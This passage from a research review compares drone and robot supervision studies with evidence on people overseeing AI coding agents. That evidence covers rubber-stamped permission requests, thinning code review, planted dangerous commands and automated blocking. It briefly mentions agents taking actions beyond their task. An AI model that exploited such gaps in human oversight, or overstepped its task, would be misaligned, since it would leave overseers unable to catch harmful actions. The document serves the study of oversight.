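Experiments with drones and robots are closer to supervising agents than air traffic control is, since the operator supervises machines that can do part of the job alone. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe how 12 people coped with running four drones each on simulated bombing missions. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and the other with 13, so the experiment shows the effect of a higher load when the number of drones stays the same.

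Overloaded operators either ignored one or more drones and concentrated on the rest, or tried to run all four and missed most of their deadlines. As examples, Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, and another who tried to run all four, missed six targets, left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, and eventually sent two drones home.

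The six predictions don't cover concentrating on some agents and ignoring the rest, because they assume that people under load give every agent less attention. Controllers have to keep every aircraft separated, so they can't ignore any. A programmer with 20 agents could leave 12 idle and review the other eight as carefully as before. The average information considered per agent would fall, as predicted, but for a different reason, so researchers need to record attention to each agent separately. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that concentrating on fewer drones worked better, but they give no scores for the two groups of overloaded operators.

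Operators also got worse at checking when they were busier. During the missions, a text message sometimes canceled a target, and operators who overlooked it could bomb the wrong place. They did so on about 19 percent of chances in the busier sessions (7 of 36) and 4 percent in the quieter ones (1 of 24). These rates assume three chances per person in a busy session and two in a quiet one, though the real number varied. Overall scores also fell in the busier sessions, so the result doesn't show that checking got worse before other work did.

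One attempt to reduce operators' workload made it worse. Operators could ask for later deadlines to spread out their work, and did so more when they were busy. For three of them, the software highlighted periods when they would have too much to do. These three became fixated on rearranging the schedule and scored significantly lower than the others in the busier sessions. Controllers develop their less demanding methods mostly through years of practice, whereas these operators had a new tool and at most two hours of training. A person supervising a new set of agents may be in the same position.

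*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) did vary the number of machines, with people controlling 4, 8 and 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots. Among those who both steered the robots and searched for victims through their cameras, performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. This seems to match the sixth prediction, but three team sizes are too few to tell a sudden fall from a gradual one. Performance per robot fell as the teams grew, even from four robots to eight, when total performance was still rising.

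Workload rose with every increase in team size, whereas Sperandio's theory would suggest that people keep it level. They may have had no less demanding method to switch to. Lewis and Sycara, who discuss the same experiment, add that people marked victims' positions on the map less accurately as the number of robots grew. If accuracy was already worse with eight robots, quality was falling while total performance was still rising, which fits the fourth prediction. However, placing a victim on the map requires knowing where the robot is and which way its camera points, so people may have lost track of the robots rather than taken less care.

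Olsen and Wood's results suggest that each interaction can also take more effort as the number of robots grows. When they slowed one type of robot to a fifth of its top speed, people kept an average of 4.4 robots moving instead of 1.6, and the calculated effort per interaction rose by 39 percent. Olsen and Wood think people spent more effort choosing which robot to help and remembering what it had been doing. Methods that take less effort help a supervisor only if they save more than this increase adds.

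*Eye activity measures as indicators of drone operators' workload* reports an eye-tracking experiment relevant to the first prediction. Operators moved their eyes between parts of the display less often as the number of suspected targets rose. They concentrated on the area they needed for attacking targets rather than the area where new targets usually appeared. The paper attributes this to the amount of thought that attacks required, although operators may have been neglecting the search to save effort.

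A person who stops looking around may not notice which machine needs help. *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) describes software that learns from a person's choices with a few robots, then picks which robot in a larger group the person would probably help first. In a study with 12 users, the software was able to assist them in a simulated navigation task. If people behave like controllers, though, their choices with a few robots reflect the standards they apply when they have time. The software might keep sending a busy operator to small problems that the operator would rather leave alone.

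Evidence for more standard instructions is mostly indirect. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. This is a good reason for people to standardize, but it doesn't show that they do. In interviews for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 missions with real robots, one operator said that with four to six robots "you literally cannot micromanage too many agents". Another always sent the same type of robot into the tunnel because it did well there, not because of the workload.

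Sending one command to many agents might also remove the limit that the sixth prediction assumes. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of large swarms of simple robots, cites earlier work in which the benefit of extra robots leveled off at about eight, but reports that some tasks have no such plateau. If one instruction moves a whole group, a hundred robots may take little more work to control than ten. This applies less to agents that each produce a different fix, because the programmer can send them all the same instructions but still has to judge each result.

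None of these experiments tests the prediction about experience. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had never operated real drones, although nine of the 12 had flown aircraft. Olsen and Wood's users spent at most two hours with the robots, which left no time to teach them higher-level strategies. The limits in these studies may therefore be partly due to the participants being beginners who had not yet found a less demanding way to work.

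## How people behave when they supervise several AI agents

Nearly all the evidence on people who supervise AI agents comes from programmers, and most of them run only one or two agents at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many tasks users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at once during a week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 11 percent never did, and 29 percent ran five or more at some point.

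Averages are lower than these peaks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers seven technical staff at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. On days when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, six of them averaged 1.05 to 1.52 agents and the seventh averaged 2.32. The predictions compared 2, 8 and 20 agents, so most of the seven still worked near the bottom of that range.

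### Approving without reading

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Even a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice harmful requests, Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers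 were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

Programmers' own accounts are similar. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 people read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away.

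Reading an agent's approval requests carefully doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports and finds that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions had gone through automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

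These findings show that people often check agents' actions poorly, but not that they check less when they supervise more agents. A single agent can produce hundreds of requests in a session.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on load comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared program. The company did not limit the use of AI tools.

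Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as developers kept using the tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company had labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

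The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The table applies these figures to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
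|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

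Some of these changes came from automation rather than from the reviewers. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed automatically grew from about 19 to 84 percent, and late in the study the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. A reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

Reviews with comments also got slower. Before the surge, 90 percent of the pull requests that received such a review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The reviewers did not get faster, so the company kept up with the volume by letting more work bypass them.

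When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have put in at least as much effort as they did for other code. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. Checking could still be thinner overall if people reviewed a smaller share of changes but gave each one more attention.

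Public projects show even less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent. People visibly took part in 16 percent. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 91 percent of the pull requests had no review comments. Many public projects have only one active developer and nobody else to review the code, so these figures don't show an effect of load.

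### Why reverts can stay flat

A revert is a pull request that undoes one already merged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not make up a larger share of a developer's pull requests after the developer started using AI. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reverts does not measure defects, outages or how hard code is to maintain.

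Developers can revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and even then they can often fix it with a new change instead. Many reverts also have nothing to do with faults that a reviewer could have caught. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can hide a large change. In it, the number of pull requests triples, and the share of serious faults that reviewers catch falls from a half to a quarter.

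| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious faults (2 percent) | 20 | 60 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 10 | 15 |
| Faults that get through | 10 | 45 |
| Reverts because of these faults (one in five) | 2 | 9 |
| Reverts for other reasons | 8 | 24 |
| Share of pull requests reverted | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Faults still in the program | 8 | 36 |

The share reverted barely moves, although more than four times as many faults remain in the program.

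A rise in bug fixes is another possible sign of missed faults. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is weak evidence that the new code was not the main cause.

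Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, reports much more alarming figures. According to Hyrax (2026), it compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers and found that incidents per pull request rose by 243 percent and monthly incidents by 58 percent. Together, these increases would mean that pull requests fell by more than half, although completed tasks rose by a third. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on the figures, even though medians of different measures need not be consistent with each other.

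### The six predictions

No study described here assigned people different numbers of agents, so all the support is indirect.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Less information about each agent | Weakly supported |
| 2. More standard instructions | Weakly supported |
| 3. Optional improvements go first | Untested |
| 4. Silent checks thin out before output falls | Supported for heavier review work, untested for more agents |
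| 5. Experienced people switch earlier and lose less | Untested, though experienced people do use less demanding methods |
| 6. Performance holds, then falls quickly | Untested |

Support for the first prediction comes mostly from interviews. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents, most often three at once. One relied on written notes about each session and said, "I'm not looking at code." Another found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries. Developers commonly chose one main task to follow closely and left the others for later, a milder version of what some overloaded drone operators did. But the interviews don't compare what the same developer looks at when running few agents and when running many.

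Nine of the 14 had also written reusable instructions for their agents, as the second prediction suggests. Codex users can save such instructions as "skills", and Johnston and colleagues found that the share of users who used at least one in a week rose from 5.4 percent in March 2026 to 26.6 percent in June. Among OpenAI staff, who run the most agents, it was 96 percent. However, OpenAI counts some built-in functions, such as image generation, as skills, and its staff share their methods with one another. People may also reuse instructions to get better results, whether or not they are busy.

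The limited evidence on optional work points away from the third prediction. Maintenance, such as tidying code and writing documentation, grew about as fast as other work at the company that He and colleagues studied. METR notes that people sometimes use agents to make tools they would otherwise have done without. An air traffic controller has to spend time on every shortcut, but an agent can do much of the optional work itself, so people may ask for more of it. The evidence doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody recorded how the same supervisors' requests changed as they took on more agents.

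The fourth prediction has the best support. Output doubled at the software company while the share of pull requests with human comments fell by almost half. A proper test would need to plant faults and measure both output and how often people catch the faults. The study by He and colleagues had no planted faults. Anthropic's experiment had a planted danger, which testers caught less often after many requests, but Anthropic did not report whether the testers' output changed.

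*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Code that The Greek Courier reprinted, found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did. New users did so throughout about 20 percent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

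Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. This takes less effort and doesn't necessarily mean less control. But once an agent no longer asks for approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so the higher rate of interruptions may not mean that experienced users watch more closely. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The study doesn't show whether experienced users change methods at a lower number of agents than new users do, or whether they miss fewer faults.

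The sixth prediction is hard to test because people avoid the loads at which they might fail. Most of the developers in the interviews kept to two to four agents. At METR, people's estimated time savings were larger on days when they ran more agents, but even the heaviest user averaged fewer than three. A researcher at Jellyfish, a company that analyzes developers' work, puts the limit for experienced engineers at four agents in a podcast that Tessl summarizes, but no published measurement supports that figure.

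Long and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks. Each developer did this once with an ordinary coding agent and once with ParallelPilot, software that helps plan the tasks, keeps a log for each agent and flags agents that need attention. With ParallelPilot, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at the busiest moment instead of 2.31, and completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review the code, so the experiment doesn't show that people can check the work of more agents.

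### Too busy to check, or no need to?

People may check less because they are overloaded or because they have come to trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32 percent said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. In response to another question, 42 percent said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. The two questions concern different checks, so the percentages don't show which cause matters more.

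When an agent has earned trust, it can be reasonable to check less of its work. Suppose 4 of every 100 fixes are faulty and a programmer tests 80 percent of them. On average, 0.8 faults get through. If a better agent makes only 1 faulty fix in 100, the programmer can test 40 percent and let through an average of 0.6. If the agent hasn't improved, testing 40 percent lets through 2.4.

Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effects of tiredness and trust. Fifty harmless requests in a row may tire a person, but they also give that person reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break partway through the session would help separate them, because it should reduce tiredness but not trust.

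The code review data point more to load than to trust. Reviewers kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, as if they had a fixed amount of time for careful review. If they had come to trust AI-written code, they would probably have commented less. They were also no less likely to review AI-written pull requests than others from the same month. But they may have trusted the automated reviewer, which would affect all pull requests alike, and the AI tools improved over the same period.

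An experiment could separate load from trust by varying both:

1. In the first hour, everyone supervises two agents. Half of the participants get agents that make few mistakes and half get agents that make many, and they learn about each mistake at once.
2. In the second hour, half of each group moves to eight agents and the rest stay with two. All agents now make mistakes at the same rate, and some fixes contain planted faults.
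3. The researchers record what share of the fixes each person tests and how many planted faults they find.

These invented results show what share of fixes people would test under each explanation.

| Explanation | 2 agents, poor record | 2 agents, good record | 8 agents, poor record | 8 agents, good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
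| Both | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

A study that compared only the first and last groups would find the same drop in all three cases, so it could not tell the cases apart. Usage data have this problem because people who run many agents have usually also had good experiences with them.

Salerno and colleagues warn that a user's repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. Software that learns from past decisions and treats these approvals as a preference would keep applying it even when the user is no longer tired or rushed.

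### Remedies borrowed from air traffic control

Controllers work with a set order of priority for their duties, standard instructions, supervisors who watch for overload, and limits on traffic. People who supervise AI agents could have similar help, but there is little evidence yet that it would work.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human approval, but they did not test this. Such a policy would give reviewers a simple order of duties by showing them where to spend their time. The closest experiment, by Yan, gives some reason for doubt. As Salerno and colleagues describe it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote rules in advance stopped fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. The rule writers set most of their rules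 to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the work, and they approved most of the actions that went too far. Controllers, by contrast, don't have to write the FAA's order of duties themselves, and an employer could likewise set the rules for its programmers.

ParallelPilot included **standard task formats** as well as the log and the alerts, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A better test would change only the format. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which 80 people each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Two of its four screens showed the same facts, but one arranged them by time and the other by their combined consequences. Researchers could compare two layouts of an agent's report in the same way and count how many planted faults people find with each.

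None of these studies tested alerts that warn people when their checking becomes less thorough. ParallelPilot alerts people when an agent is waiting for them, which keeps work moving but may leave even less time for checking. Software could instead use the method of Anthropic's experiment, occasionally showing users a fake dangerous request that could do no harm and telling them if they approved it. This would measure attention directly, whereas the time a person spends on a request does not show whether they understood it. Frequent tests might annoy people or teach them to spot only the fakes.

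**Limits on new work** would protect checking most directly, but they would greatly slow the growth in output. In the earlier table, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, while the number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to 65. If the company had kept commenting on 39 percent of pull requests, reviewers could have handled only about 167, so output would have grown by two-thirds instead of tripling. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, but no company in these studies tried limiting new work.

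The remedies with the most evidence reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. One is a sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent.

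Another approach is an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers. Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison doesn't include how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Auto mode also doesn't guard against badly written code, so people still have to review the result.

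People may be a poor backup for such a check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through. They caught more at the start of a session, though still only about one in six, so they might do better if they saw fewer requests.
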